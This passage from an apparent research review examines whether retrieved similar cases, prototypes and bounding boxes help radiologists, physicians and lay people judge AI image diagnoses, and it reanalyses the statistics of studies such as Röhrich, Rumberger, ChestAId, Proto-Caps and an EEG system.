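The volunteers caught more than twice as many errors when they could see the alternatives. The difference in overall accuracy was 10 points, but it would have been about 8 if both groups had seen an even split of right and wrong labels. The group with neighbours from one species happened to get more wrong labels than right ones. Everyone in this experiment saw neighbours, so it shows that one display is better than the other at revealing errors, but it didn't test whether either is better than the photograph alone. In the earlier bird experiment, people who saw neighbours from the predicted class accepted 66.8% of wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues give this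 figure as 81.5%, which is the acceptance rate for all labels, right and wrong.

In both experiments, the displays that helped people reject wrong labels also led them to reject more right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI errs:

accuracy = share of labels that are right × rate of accepting them + share that are wrong × rate of rejecting them

The classifier in the probable-species experiment gets 88.6% of ordinary test photographs right, so a person who accepted every label would also score 88.6%. If people behaved on those photographs as they did in the experiment, they would score about 83% with neighbours from the predicted species and 76% with neighbours from five species. The display with five species does better only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong, and for the boxes in the visual-correspondence experiment the threshold is about 31%.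 These numbers are rough, because people might well accept more labels if they met fewer errors. Accuracy also counts wrongly accepting a label and wrongly rejecting one as equally serious. In a hospital, catching a cancer that the AI would otherwise have missed may justify a false alarm that leads to a second look.

Dividing the work between people and AI also helped less with birds. In the visual-correspondence study, teams in which people decided only the AI's uncertain cases beat the AI alone by an average of 2.1 points for everyday objects and 0.02 points for birds. People who can't recognise the species can't help much with the cases that are hard for the AI. Ordinary neighbours did not change that, and the team that used them did 0.7 points worse than the AI alone.

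### Can lay people stand in for radiologists?

All of these experiments are partly attempts to learn about experts without recruiting any. Researchers can find hundreds of lay participants online within days, whereas the test of Proto-Caps on lung nodules had six radiologists. A lay person looking at a tern often can't tell whether the AI has named the right species, just as a radiologist looking at a faint shadow often can't tell whether it is pneumonia. In both cases, a wrong answer and the examples shown with it can look right.

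Radiologists know more about anatomy than lay people do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may judge X-rays by whatever is most conspicuous, because they know too little about the body to notice the features that matter. A radiologist may also know that the patient has a fever, or that last year's X-ray looked the same, whereas participants in the X-ray experiment had only the images.

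Knowledge of normal variation is harder to supply. The shadow of a nipple on a chest X-ray can look like a small tumour in the lung. A radiologist has seen many nipple shadows and will consider that possibility, but a lay person who sees the shadow next to a past case with a real tumour will probably find the match convincing. Ford and Keane's participants had the same difficulty with Kannada numerals, and the typical images they saw at the start evidently did not solve it.

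Research on expertise reviewed by Ford and Keane suggests that physicians' extra knowledge may not make them less vulnerable to misleading examples, and so lay studies may not overstate the danger. In a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, explanations increased trust in a decision-support system among people who knew the field but not among people who didn't. Ford and Keane suggest that experts fill out an explanation with what they already know. If so, a radiologist might see a meaningful resemblance in a retrieved X-ray that a lay person would miss, and might be more persuaded by it, rightly or wrongly. Nourani, King and Ragan also found that experts who saw an AI's errors early trusted it less than experts who first saw it succeed, while novices overestimated its accuracy whichever came first.

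Experts also have less room to improve on an easy task. Most radiologists could presumably tell a normal X-ray from a clear pneumonia without any examples, so the 15-point gain that Liu and colleagues measured could shrink to almost nothing on the same images, though it might not on harder ones. Testing radiologists on unfamiliar kinds of image instead would not help, because their expertise would not carry over. Searston and Tangen found that fingerprint examiners outperformed novices on fingerprints but not on upside-down faces.

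Trainees fall between these groups, and their skill grows during training. Krupinski and colleagues followed trainee pathologists over several years and found that they became steadily more efficient at finding the important details in an image. A trainee in the first months is probably closer to a lay person who has passed a quiz than a consultant is, especially on unusual cases. The system can also supply some of the missing knowledge. When Dikmen and Burns told non-experts in an investment task why each factor mattered, the participants made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted the AI less.

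The finding most likely to carry over to physicians is that people accept wrong labels more easily when they see neighbours only from the predicted class. This effect follows from how the neighbours are chosen, and it requires only that the viewer can't see what separates two similar classes. Radiologists have this difficulty with some pairs of diseases, and trainees have it with more. Showing physicians the closest cases of several probable diagnoses is therefore worth testing, with a separate measure of how many correct answers they reject as a result.

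The human-compatible embedding is a weaker candidate in its present form, because it learned what lay people find similar. Liu and colleagues expect that experts would still do better with it than with a standard embedding, but they did not test this. A version for radiologists would have to learn from radiologists' judgements, and it might place two X-rays far apart even if crowdworkers would call them nearly identical.

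## Do radiologists diagnose better when they can look up similar cases?

A radiologist who is unsure of a diagnosis often looks for similar earlier cases, perhaps in a textbook or on Radiopaedia, a free online collection of radiology cases and articles. Radiologists mostly have to search these sources by words, which is hard when they can't yet name what the scan shows. Content-based image retrieval lets them search with the scan itself. In the studies below, radiologists make the diagnosis themselves and consult the retrieved cases as they would a book, rather than being shown cases to justify a diagnosis that an AI has already made.

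Most of these studies concern interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 disorders, many of which inflame or scar the lungs. Many are rare, several look alike on CT, and even experienced radiologists agree only moderately about them, so a good reference tool could help a lot.

### From a marked region to a list of past cases

In a typical search described in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), the radiologist draws a rectangle around a suspicious area on a CT slice. A neural network turns this area into an embedding and estimates which three of 19 lung patterns it most probably shows, such as honeycombing (clusters of small cysts) or ground-glass opacity (a hazy whitening). The program then searches more than five billion small patches from 6,542 CT scans for those with the closest embeddings, measured by straight-line distance.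 Measuring billions of distances would take too long, so the developers sorted the patches in advance by pattern and rough position in the embedding space, which cuts the search time to less than a second.

The radiologist sees similar cases for each of the three patterns, along with a list of diseases that can cause the main pattern, links to Radiopaedia and notes on common pitfalls. Experts had labelled the patterns in the stored scans, but the search database had no curated diagnoses for individual patients. Röhrich and colleagues recommend adding them. Without them, the retrieved images mainly help the radiologist name a pattern, and the accompanying text connects it to a disease.

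Similar Patient Search, a tool from Siemens Healthineers, sorts its results by disease instead. In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a version with scans of 621 patients who had one of 69 lung diseases. It lists the eight diseases whose images most closely match the marked region, each with example images and pages from a medical reference work. This ranking is close to diagnostic advice, although the program doesn't select a single diagnosis.

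A search also returns many irrelevant cases. In *Testing of the assisting software for radiologists analysing head CT images* (Martynov, Mitropolskii and colleagues, 2017), two junior radiologists in Finland judged the first ten images from each search of a head CT archive. On average they marked 39% as relevant, although 93% of the searches returned at least one relevant scan. The software was an older type that compared visual features such as texture and shape, but a radiologist using any such tool still has to decide which results are relevant.

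### Eight radiologists and 108 chest scans

Röhrich and colleagues tested their tool with four residents and four senior radiologists, none of whom specialised in lungs. Each read 27 chest CTs without the tool and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different ones with it. Both phases covered the same 108 patients, but no radiologist read scans from the same patient twice. In both phases, the radiologists could use books and websites but could not see earlier scans or laboratory results.

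Röhrich and colleagues report in their abstract that overall accuracy rose from 34.7% without the tool to 42.2% with it (p = 0.083). Their table shows that these percentages cover only the readings in which a radiologist looked something up, whether with the tool or elsewhere. The counts below are derived from the published percentages.

| Correct diagnoses | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
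| Radiologist looked something up | 33 of 95 (34.7%) | 65 of 154 (42.2%) |
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) |
| All readings | 97 of 216 (44.9%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Across all readings, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The study was only large enough to detect a gain of about 12 points, so it may have missed a smaller real one.

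Accuracy rose by 7.5 points in one group and 5.4 in the other but by only 1.8 overall because radiologists chose when to look things up, and they did so far more often when the tool was available. Suppose 100 scans include 30 easy ones, which radiologists get right 60% of the time, 30 moderate ones (50%) and 40 hard ones (35%). Without the tool, they look things up only for the hard scans, and get 35% of those and 55% of the others right. With the tool, they also look things up for the moderate scans, so accuracy is 41% with a look-up and 60% without. Both figures are higher, but the radiologists get 47 scans right with or without the tool.

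The senior radiologists' results fit this pattern closely. They looked something up in 40 of 108 readings without the tool and 91 of 107 with it. With the tool, their accuracy rose by 17 points in readings with a look-up and by 11 points in readings without one, but by only 3 points overall. Later papers have nonetheless repeated the abstract's figures. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, quote them as an improvement and infer that retrieval also helps experienced radiologists.

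The better-known result, a 31.3% drop in reading time, comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. The tool led radiologists to search more often, so this adjustment leaves out the time added by the extra searches. The unadjusted average was 279 seconds per scan without the tool and 222 with it, a 20% drop. This figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how long its radiologists will take.

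Even the 20% may not come from the tool. Average time also fell from 186 to 115 seconds in readings where the radiologist looked nothing up, and so didn't use the tool. Some of that drop may have occurred because only the easiest scans remained in this group. Practice may also have contributed, because the phase with the tool always came second. By then, the typical resident had written about 230 more chest CT reports and the typical senior radiologist about 320 more. Röhrich and colleagues reply that both groups got faster, although the extra reports added relatively little to the senior radiologists' experience. That makes greater skill at reading CTs a less likely explanation, but the radiologists may also have been faster because they were doing the study's task for the second time.

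Some of the researchers worked for contextflow, the Viennese company that makes the tool. But an independent observer timed the readings, which gives some protection against bias.

### Thirty-six radiologists and eye tumours

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) deals with several of these problems. Masses in and around the eye are rare, and 28 of the 36 participating radiologists had little or no experience of reading MRI scans of the area. Each diagnosed eight patients, four with a retrieval tool and four without. Half of the participants had the tool for the first four patients and half for the last four, so practice could not favour either condition. Participants could use Radiopaedia, Google and other references for all eight patients. A specialist who did not know which readings had used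 the tool then judged whether each diagnosis was close enough to lead to the right treatment.

Participants diagnosed 91 of 144 scans correctly without the tool (63.2%) and 106 of 144 with it (73.6%). The 10.4-point gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and by a rough calculation its plausible range is about zero to 21 points. Average reading time hardly changed, at 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it.

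Rumberger and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, which groups readings by the references participants used. Accuracy was 55.9% with ordinary references only, 70.6% with the retrieval tool only, and 83.3% with both. They left out the 54 readings in which participants consulted nothing, because people skip references when they recognise a disease immediately. This creates the same distortion as in Röhrich's figures. Participants got about 80% of the 54 right, calculated from the published totals, and 43 of them came from the phase without the tool. When the tool was available, participants looked up almost everything, including scans they would otherwise have recognised at a glance. The accuracy figure for ordinary references therefore covers mostly hard scans, while the figure for the tool includes easy ones as well. The 29% time saving that Rumberger and colleagues report comes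 from the same comparison and disappears when all readings are included.

The 10.4-point gain is more trustworthy because the researchers, not the participants, decided when the tool was available. The gain may still be somewhat higher than it would be in a hospital, since every disease in the test was also in the tool's database. The tool would give only wrong suggestions for a disease missing from its database.

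The tool also appeared to make some diagnoses worse. Accuracy went up for 21 of the 48 patients, stayed the same for 18 and went down for 9. For three patients, two out of three radiologists were right without the tool and none out of three with it. With so few readings per patient, some reversals like these will happen by chance. Radiologists may also take a retrieved case as stronger evidence than it is, but Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether misleading cases caused the reversals.

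### Where the largest gains come from

Böttcher and colleagues report that diagnostic accuracy for interstitial lung disease rose from 35.7% without Similar Patient Search to 53.6% with it (p = 0.302), but the two percentages describe different patients. The 35.7% comes from a set of 14 scans that two residents read first without the tool and six weeks later with it. The 53.6% comes from another set of 14 scans, which the residents read twice, each time free to use the tool or not.

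| Correct diagnoses by two residents | Earlier session | Later session |
|---|---|---|
| First set of 14 patients | 10 of 28 (no tool) | 13 of 28 (tool required) |
| Second set of 14 patients | 15 of 28 (tool optional) | 15 of 28 (tool optional) |

For the same patients, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 46.4%, a difference of three diagnoses, all from one resident. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of retrieval in radiology, lists four readers for this study, but Böttcher and colleagues describe only the two residents and one expert. The expert always had the tool, so we can't tell whether it helped them. They called its results relevant for 27 of the 28 scans, even though the top result matched a pattern in the marked region for only 16 of the 24 abnormal scans.

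Böttcher and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies of the same product. Both studies found statistically significant gains, but only one found gains much larger than theirs. They quote the figures correctly, but both studies tested the tool under more favourable conditions. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021), three medical students and three residents read 50 CTs without the tool, then read the same scans with it two months later. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% for students and from 60.7% to 93.3% for residents.

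Participants had no reference material in the first round, but the tool gave them a textbook and filters for clinical facts such as smoking. Pogarell and colleagues also chose diseases that the database covered and scans that showed typical signs of them. Participants could name up to three diseases, and their answer counted as correct if any one disease was right. Patients in a clinic may have diseases outside the database or atypical scans, so we shouldn't expect 93% there.

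Haubold and colleagues ran a similar study with five residents, who named up to three diseases for each of 50 patients. On average, they included the right disease for 9.2 patients (18.4%) without help and for 16.8 (33.6%) with the tool at least three months later. (Their table of individual results gives a slightly lower unaided average of 8.6.) These residents did about as well with the tool as Pogarell's students did without it. The choice of patients, the short medical histories that Pogarell's participants received and the residents' lesser experience may all have contributed to the difference between the two studies.

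To test whether practice explained the gain, Haubold and colleagues asked three residents to read the scans again a year later without the tool, and then with it on the same day. Scores did not rise significantly from the earlier aided round to the unaided one, though a rise might be expected if practice were the main cause. They rose again when the residents used the tool. This is reasonable evidence that practice alone did not explain the gain, but the residents were also seeing the same scans for the second time that day. The test doesn't separate the effect of the similar cases from that of the reference pages, and Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the tool is better than a well-written book.

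Two studies from South Korea showed readers the three CTs most similar to the one they were diagnosing. Choe and colleagues tested eight physicians in 2022, and accuracy rose from 46.1% before they saw the retrieved scans to 60.9% afterwards. Agreement between the physicians rose from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.47. Higher agreement alone would not show that they diagnosed better, because physicians who see the same three scans may converge on the same mistake. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep learning can improve the diagnostic accuracy of interstitial lung disease*, the 80 test scans came from the same collection as the retrieved ones. Scans from a different hospital might be harder to match.

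Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of content-based image retrieval on the accuracy and inter-reader agreement*, studied usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring that can spare a patient a biopsy if it is recognized on a scan. In their review, Spada and colleagues say the study had nine readers and 100 test scans, and that accuracy and agreement improved across levels of experience. Coreline Soft, a company that lists one of its products with the study, mentions three radiologists and 321 scans in its summary. The two accounts may describe different parts of the work. The review gives no figures for the improvement, so the study adds little to an estimate of how much looking up similar cases helps.

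### How much do the similar cases contribute?

| Study | Readers | References allowed without the tool | Tool always second | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 | yes | yes | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 | yes | no | 63.2% | 73.6% |
| Böttcher and colleagues, same patients | 2 | yes | yes | 35.7% | 46.4% |
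| Choe and colleagues | 8 | yes | yes | 46.1% | 60.9% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 | no | yes | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Pogarell and colleagues, residents | 3 | no | yes | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues, students | 3 | no | yes | 30.0% | 85.3% |

The three largest gains come from studies in which people had nothing to consult without the tool. Haubold's gain is barely larger than Choe's, so access to references can't fully explain the differences, and the studies differ in many other ways. Still, anyone who compares using a tool that contains a textbook with having no textbook will attribute any benefit from the text to the images.

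Pogarell and colleagues also asked participants to name the main pattern in each scan. With the tool, students named the right pattern in 83.3% of scans, compared with 60.0% without it, and residents in 85.3%, compared with 76.0%. Their diagnoses improved far more. Similar images should help most with recognising a pattern, whereas people can learn which diseases produce it from text, or narrow them down with a filter. The comparison isn't exact, because participants had three attempts at the disease and only one at the pattern, but it suggests that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from information about diseases, including the list of candidates.

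Practice seems to affect speed more than accuracy. Böttcher's residents read the second set of patients twice under the same conditions. They got 15 of 28 diagnoses right both times, but their median time per scan fell by 36%, from 159 to 102.5 seconds. They used the tool slightly less often in the later session. They may have remembered some scans, which Röhrich's radiologists could not do. Still, the residents got faster without any new help, so it is risky to attribute the 20% drop in reading time in Röhrich's study to retrieval.

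Whether a tool saves time probably depends on what it replaces. Haubold's residents had nothing to search without the tool, and they took 22% longer with it, although the difference had shrunk to 7% by the second half of the scans. Rumberger's participants used Radiopaedia for 60% of the scans without the tool and 18% with it, so searching with the tool largely replaced searching Radiopaedia, and the total time stayed the same.

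Pogarell's students gained more than the residents, who had less room to improve, but beginners did not benefit most in every study. Gains also varied among Haubold's five residents, one of whom went from 5 correctly diagnosed patients to 19 and another from 10 to 11. In Rumberger's study, senior radiologists showed the largest difference of any professional grade, at 40.7% with ordinary references and 77.4% with the retrieval tool, though that comparison covers only 58 readings and has the distortion described above. Experience with the particular disease may matter more than rank, since a senior radiologist who rarely sees eye tumours may need examples as much as a resident does.

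Together, these studies make a moderate gain in accuracy plausible for radiologists diagnosing rare diseases outside their specialty. Rumberger's 10-point gain is the best available estimate, because that study balanced the order and let everyone use ordinary references. But it measures the value of the whole tool, including the list of diseases. None of these studies compared the tool with an identical one that showed unrelated cases.

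### Letting the expert steer the search

A radiologist or pathologist may dislike the retrieved cases because the program matched the wrong feature. No single definition of similarity suits every case, so the program in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) lets the user adjust it. The program, SMILY, searches for microscope images of tissue. Pathologists can crop the image to the part that matters, mark good results to get more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands, which help to grade prostate cancer.

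The slider moves the query within the embedding space. Pathologists first label some images that show fused glands, and a simple classifier finds the direction in which these differ from other images. If the query is at (2, 2) and that direction is (0.6, 0.8), setting the slider to 0.5 moves the query to (2.3, 2.4), and the program shows the images nearest the new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one learned from all the labels. When pathologists compared results without knowing which came from the slider, they saw more of the intended concept in the shifted results 99% of the time.

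Cai and colleagues then had 12 pathologists each grade six prostate images that colleagues had previously disagreed on, three using SMILY and three using a plain list of similar images. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the usefulness of the images they found 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 with the plain list, and all 12 preferred SMILY. Neither their accuracy (p = 0.55) nor their confidence (p = 0.7) differed significantly. The study was too small to detect a subtle difference in accuracy, and because the pathologists had similar images in both conditions, it can't show whether such images help at all. It does show that experts can clearly prefer one way of finding examples even when it doesn't measurably improve their diagnoses. Similarly, Ford and Keane's participants rated explanations helpful where they needed them least.

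Some of the pathologists who were unsure between two cancer grades also moved the fused-glands slider back and forth to check which grades earlier patients had received at each setting. This let them place a borderline case on a continuous scale, which they can't do with a textbook. But it could mislead them, because at the highest setting the program sometimes returned harmless connective tissue whose small dots resemble tightly fused glands.

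### Can hospitals already buy such a tool?

Several of the studies above describe a commercially available search for similar cases, although Spada and colleagues state in their review that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology and that the few prototypes remain in academic settings. Böttcher and colleagues, whose study appears in the review's table, used what they describe as commercially available Siemens software with the search built in. Pogarell and colleagues also call Similar Patient Search commercially available. Haubold and colleagues, some of whom worked for Siemens, tested a prototype but wrote in 2023 that the product was on offer with the same search algorithm.

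Röhrich's tool is weaker evidence because Röhrich and colleagues call it a research prototype of contextflow SEARCH Lung CT, which does not establish that hospitals could buy the finished product at the time. Spada and colleagues may have meant something narrower, such as a system that works across many organs, but they don't define the term. Their broader point, that few hospitals use retrieval in daily work, could be true even if a product was on sale. They cite a survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported using AI, and note that such tools focus on detection, classification and reporting.

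They attribute the slow uptake partly to regulation, since American and European rules mainly address programs that give a yes-or-no output, not a ranking of past patients. Privacy is another concern, because every result is a real person's scan, and a rare disease combined with unusual anatomy might identify someone even without a name.

Collecting enough confirmed cases of rare diseases is also difficult. For some of the rarest, Haubold and colleagues had to use old scans that the hospital had stored only as slices 5 millimetres thick. The version they tested therefore accepted only slices of that thickness, although guidelines recommend much thinner ones for detecting scarred lungs.

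## What happens when an example is offered as the reason for an AI diagnosis?

The retrieval tools described so far left the diagnosis to the radiologist. When an AI gives its own diagnosis and shows a past case to support it, the radiologist also has to decide whether to believe that diagnosis.

### An earlier patient as the argument

Doyle and Cunningham (2006) describe an early program of this kind in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*. The program advised emergency physicians on whether to admit infants with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. It compared nine of the infant's clinical features, including the response to treatment, with those of earlier patients, then recommended admission or discharge and showed an earlier patient whose case supported the recommendation. Doyle argues in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based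 Reasoning* that a past case is often not enough by itself, so the program added a short text on why the case was suitable and, in some situations, where it was not.

The program chose the patient who best supported its recommendation, not necessarily the nearest neighbour. In one printed example, it recommended admitting a baby aged 1.2 months and cited a baby aged 1.8 months who had responded better to treatment but was still admitted. If the older baby needed to be admitted, the younger one presumably did too. But the older baby had also struggled more visibly to breathe before treatment, so a physician could reasonably reject the comparison.

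Doyle and Cunningham concluded that such explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. A follow-up, *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008), found that opinions of an example depend heavily on who gives them. Clinicians rated the program's output for 109 infants they had treated, and two specialists who had published on bronchiolitis rated the same output. The specialists agreed moderately on whether the recommendation was right (kappa 0.56), but their agreement on whether the earlier patient was a useful explanation was no better than chance (kappa −0.01). The treating clinicians gave higher ratings than either specialist.

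The clinicians received the output only on their next shift, so that it could not influence the infants' care. This precaution means the ratings can't show whether the examples would have changed anyone's decision.

### Boxes and prototypes on chest X-rays

An online experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024 did measure decisions. The participants were 220 physicians in the United States, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were early in their careers, with 166 residents and a median of three years in practice. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice attributed to "ChestAId", which the researchers described as a deep-learning tool about as accurate as experts. The tool did not exist, and radiologists had prepared the advice in advance. Each participant got correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two.

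For each patient, the physician read a short history, opened the X-ray and then called up ChestAId's advice. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a prototype, here a single X-ray of another patient with the diagnosis ChestAId had named. They also read that the AI had found the two images similar. For a 63-year-old man with a cough, for instance, ChestAId suggested pneumonia at the top of the right lung and either boxed the area or showed another patient's pneumonia next to his X-ray. The physician could accept, edit or reject the suggestion.

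| | Boxes | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians did clearly better with boxes than with prototypes (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). When it was wrong, the researchers found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.39), but this doesn't show that the two formats are equally risky. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from an 11-point advantage for prototypes to a 6-point advantage for boxes. Physicians given wrong advice misdiagnosed about three in four patients with either format.

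Three in four pieces of advice were right, so the overall accuracy was roughly:

boxes: 0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 23.6% = 75.5%

prototypes: 0.75 × 85.3% + 0.25 × 26.1% = 70.5%

A physician who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The group with boxes scored about the same, and the group with prototypes did worse. Per 100 cases, physicians with prototypes corrected ChestAId about 6.5 times but gave a wrong diagnosis about 11 times when its advice was right.

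Physicians would score higher with prototypes than with boxes only if the advice were right less than about a quarter of the time, and even that assumes that the prototypes' small advantage under wrong advice is real. A more accurate AI would increase the advantage of boxes. If 95% of the advice were right and physicians behaved the same way, they would score about 89% with boxes and 82% with prototypes. Underreliance becomes the more harmful mistake as AI improves, and prototypes led to more of it than boxes did in this experiment.

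### A box also shows where to look

The advantage of boxes varied a great deal between patients. These are the results for all eight X-rays when the advice was right:

| Correct diagnosis | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture | 64% | 46% |
| Hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) | 97% | 80% |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 99% | 90% |
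| Left pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 96% | 90% |
| Dislocated joint between collarbone and breastbone | 100% | 94% |
| Normal | 94% | 90% |
| Right pneumothorax | 97% | 97% |
| Pneumonia, upper right lung | 94% | 96% |

Without the rib fracture and the hernia, accuracy would be 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with prototypes, which halves the gap. A broken rib can be a faint line on one of 24 ribs. A box shows the physician where that line is, while a prototype, an X-ray of another patient's broken rib, only shows what to look for. Pneumonia that fills part of a lung is easier to find, and accuracy there was about the same with both formats.

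This interpretation goes beyond what the researchers tested, and eight X-rays are too few to establish it. If it is right, the boxes did better partly because they showed physicians part of the answer. A system could combine boxes and examples by putting one box on the patient's X-ray and another on the matching part of the example.

Results varied even more when the advice was wrong, although each percentage is based on only 19 to 39 readings. When ChestAId misdiagnosed the pneumonia as congested blood vessels, about half of the physicians got the diagnosis right (58% with prototypes, 48% with boxes). When it misdiagnosed the rib fracture as a lung nodule, only 6% got the diagnosis right with prototypes and 22% with boxes.

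### Quick agreement, expertise and opinions

The researchers also measured what they call "simple trust", which is how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the number of seconds the physician took. A physician who adopts the advice after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who adopts it after 20. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this kind of trust as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could make overreliance worse.

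The measure doesn't quite support that description. Comparing two X-rays takes longer than checking a box, so physicians with prototypes would score lower even if they were no more careful. They spent about four seconds longer on each piece of advice, but there is no good evidence that this helped them catch more errors.

The effect of the explanation depended on the physician's expertise and the AI's stated confidence, which the researchers set at random between 65% and 94% for each piece of advice. High-confidence advice came with tight boxes or a classic example of the disease, and low-confidence advice came with looser boxes or a subtler example. When the advice was right, radiologists did measurably better with boxes than with examples only when confidence was low, while other physicians did so only when it was high. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists find high-confidence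 boxes especially persuasive, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of low-confidence examples.

Because the subtle examples always came with a low number, we can't tell whether the number or the picture put the radiologists off. This matters because a real search will often return subtle or atypical cases. If such cases lead radiologists to reject correct answers, a retrieval system could do worse than these prototypes did.

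The physicians noticed none of this. The format had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Ford and Keane's questionnaires similarly failed to show how many wrong Kannada labels people had missed. Radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while the difference for the other physicians was only 0.39 points. So radiologists had some sense of when the advice was bad, though they may not always have acted on it.

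### What the ChestAId experiment leaves open

Radiologists picked every prototype by hand, so the results may not hold for examples that a retrieval program finds. Physicians also saw just one example, always of the diagnosis that ChestAId had named. In the bird experiments, lay people caught more errors when they could see examples of the alternatives.

No group received the advice without an explanation, either. Gaube and colleagues reported in 2023 that physicians who were not radiologists benefited from correct advice on chest X-rays when it came with an explanation marked on the image. Prototypes could be less helpful than such marks but still better than no explanation, or they could be worse than no explanation if an unconvincing example makes physicians doubt an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

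The setting was also artificial, because physicians worked through a website, without the time pressure of a hospital or a real patient whom a mistake could harm. They had no record of ChestAId's past performance beyond the claim that it matched experts.

### Lung nodules explained one feature at a time

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, used a real model and included advice without an explanation. The model, Proto-Caps, rates from 1 to 5 how likely a nodule (a small, roughly round growth) on a lung CT is to be cancer. It first judges features radiologists also use, such as how sharp the nodule's edge is and whether spikes radiate from it. For each feature, it finds the closest prototype, a nodule from its training data, and adopts the score radiologists gave that nodule. It then combines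 the matched prototypes into a cancer rating. A radiologist can see one example for the edge and another for the spikes, which is more specific than a whole X-ray labelled "pneumonia".

Six radiologists from the University Hospital in Ulm, four of them with more than nine years of experience, each assessed 36 nodules. They saw only the model's cancer rating for 12 nodules, the rating and feature scores for another 12, and the rating, feature scores and prototypes for the last 12. The model was wrong on half of the nodules by design, although it gets about 93% right in ordinary tests.

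The radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes when the model was right. When it was wrong, scores alone made little difference to their accuracy, but it fell when prototypes were added. Their confidence in wrong ratings also tended to rise as the explanation included more. At face value, this suggests that it was the prototypes that persuaded them.

The evidence for that is weak. Each condition had different nodules, so the six wrong ratings shown with prototypes may have been harder to spot than the other twelve. Gallée and colleagues present the accuracies only as box plots, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. In *Proto-Caps*, a later article on the model, some of the same researchers write that radiologists saw three variants of explanation for each case. That would have been a fairer comparison, but it doesn't match the original description of 12 nodules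 per variant.

The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as right if it fell within one point of the reference rating. For a nodule rated 4, answers of 3, 4 and 5 were all correct, so if a wrong prediction moved a radiologist from 4 to 3, the score would not change. The radiologists saw only one flat slice of each nodule, whereas they normally scroll through the whole scan and know the patient's history. Gallée and colleagues think this may have made them less confident and easier to influence.

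The radiologists' opinions were fairly positive. Five of the six said that the feature scores helped them judge whether a nodule was cancer, and three said the same of the prototypes. One said that examples can draw a radiologist's attention to parts of a nodule overlooked at first. But the results still led the developers to recommend limited use. *Proto-Caps* suggests using the model mainly during development and testing, and in practice only as an alarm that appears when the radiologist may have missed a cancer.

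This would spare radiologists from seeing examples in most cases. But a false alarm would still come with persuasive example images and might lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

### Brain recordings and non-specialists

The largest gain comes from outside radiology. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that classifies electroencephalography (EEG) recordings. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and intensive care units use it to watch for seizures and related patterns that can also harm the brain. The system classifies a recording as a seizure, one of four related patterns, or "other" by comparing it with prototypes, which are real recordings. Some prototypes represent a single class and others a transition between two, because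 many recordings fall between classes.

Eight people classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several physicians, but no EEG specialists. Half had the system's help the first time and half the second time. The help consisted of one comparable prototype and a bar chart of the system's probabilities for the six classes. Average accuracy was 71% with help and 47% without, and all eight people did better with help. They also took longer with it, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

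This is good evidence that the system as a whole helped people who were not specialists. It is much weaker evidence for the prototypes, because nobody saw the bar chart without one. A participant who ignored the prototype and chose the class with the tallest bar might have gained just as much. According to a Duke University press release (Medical Xpress, 2024), the participants also outperformed people who had used a similar system without explanations in an earlier study. But the two studies may have differed in their participants and recordings, so the prototypes may not explain the difference.

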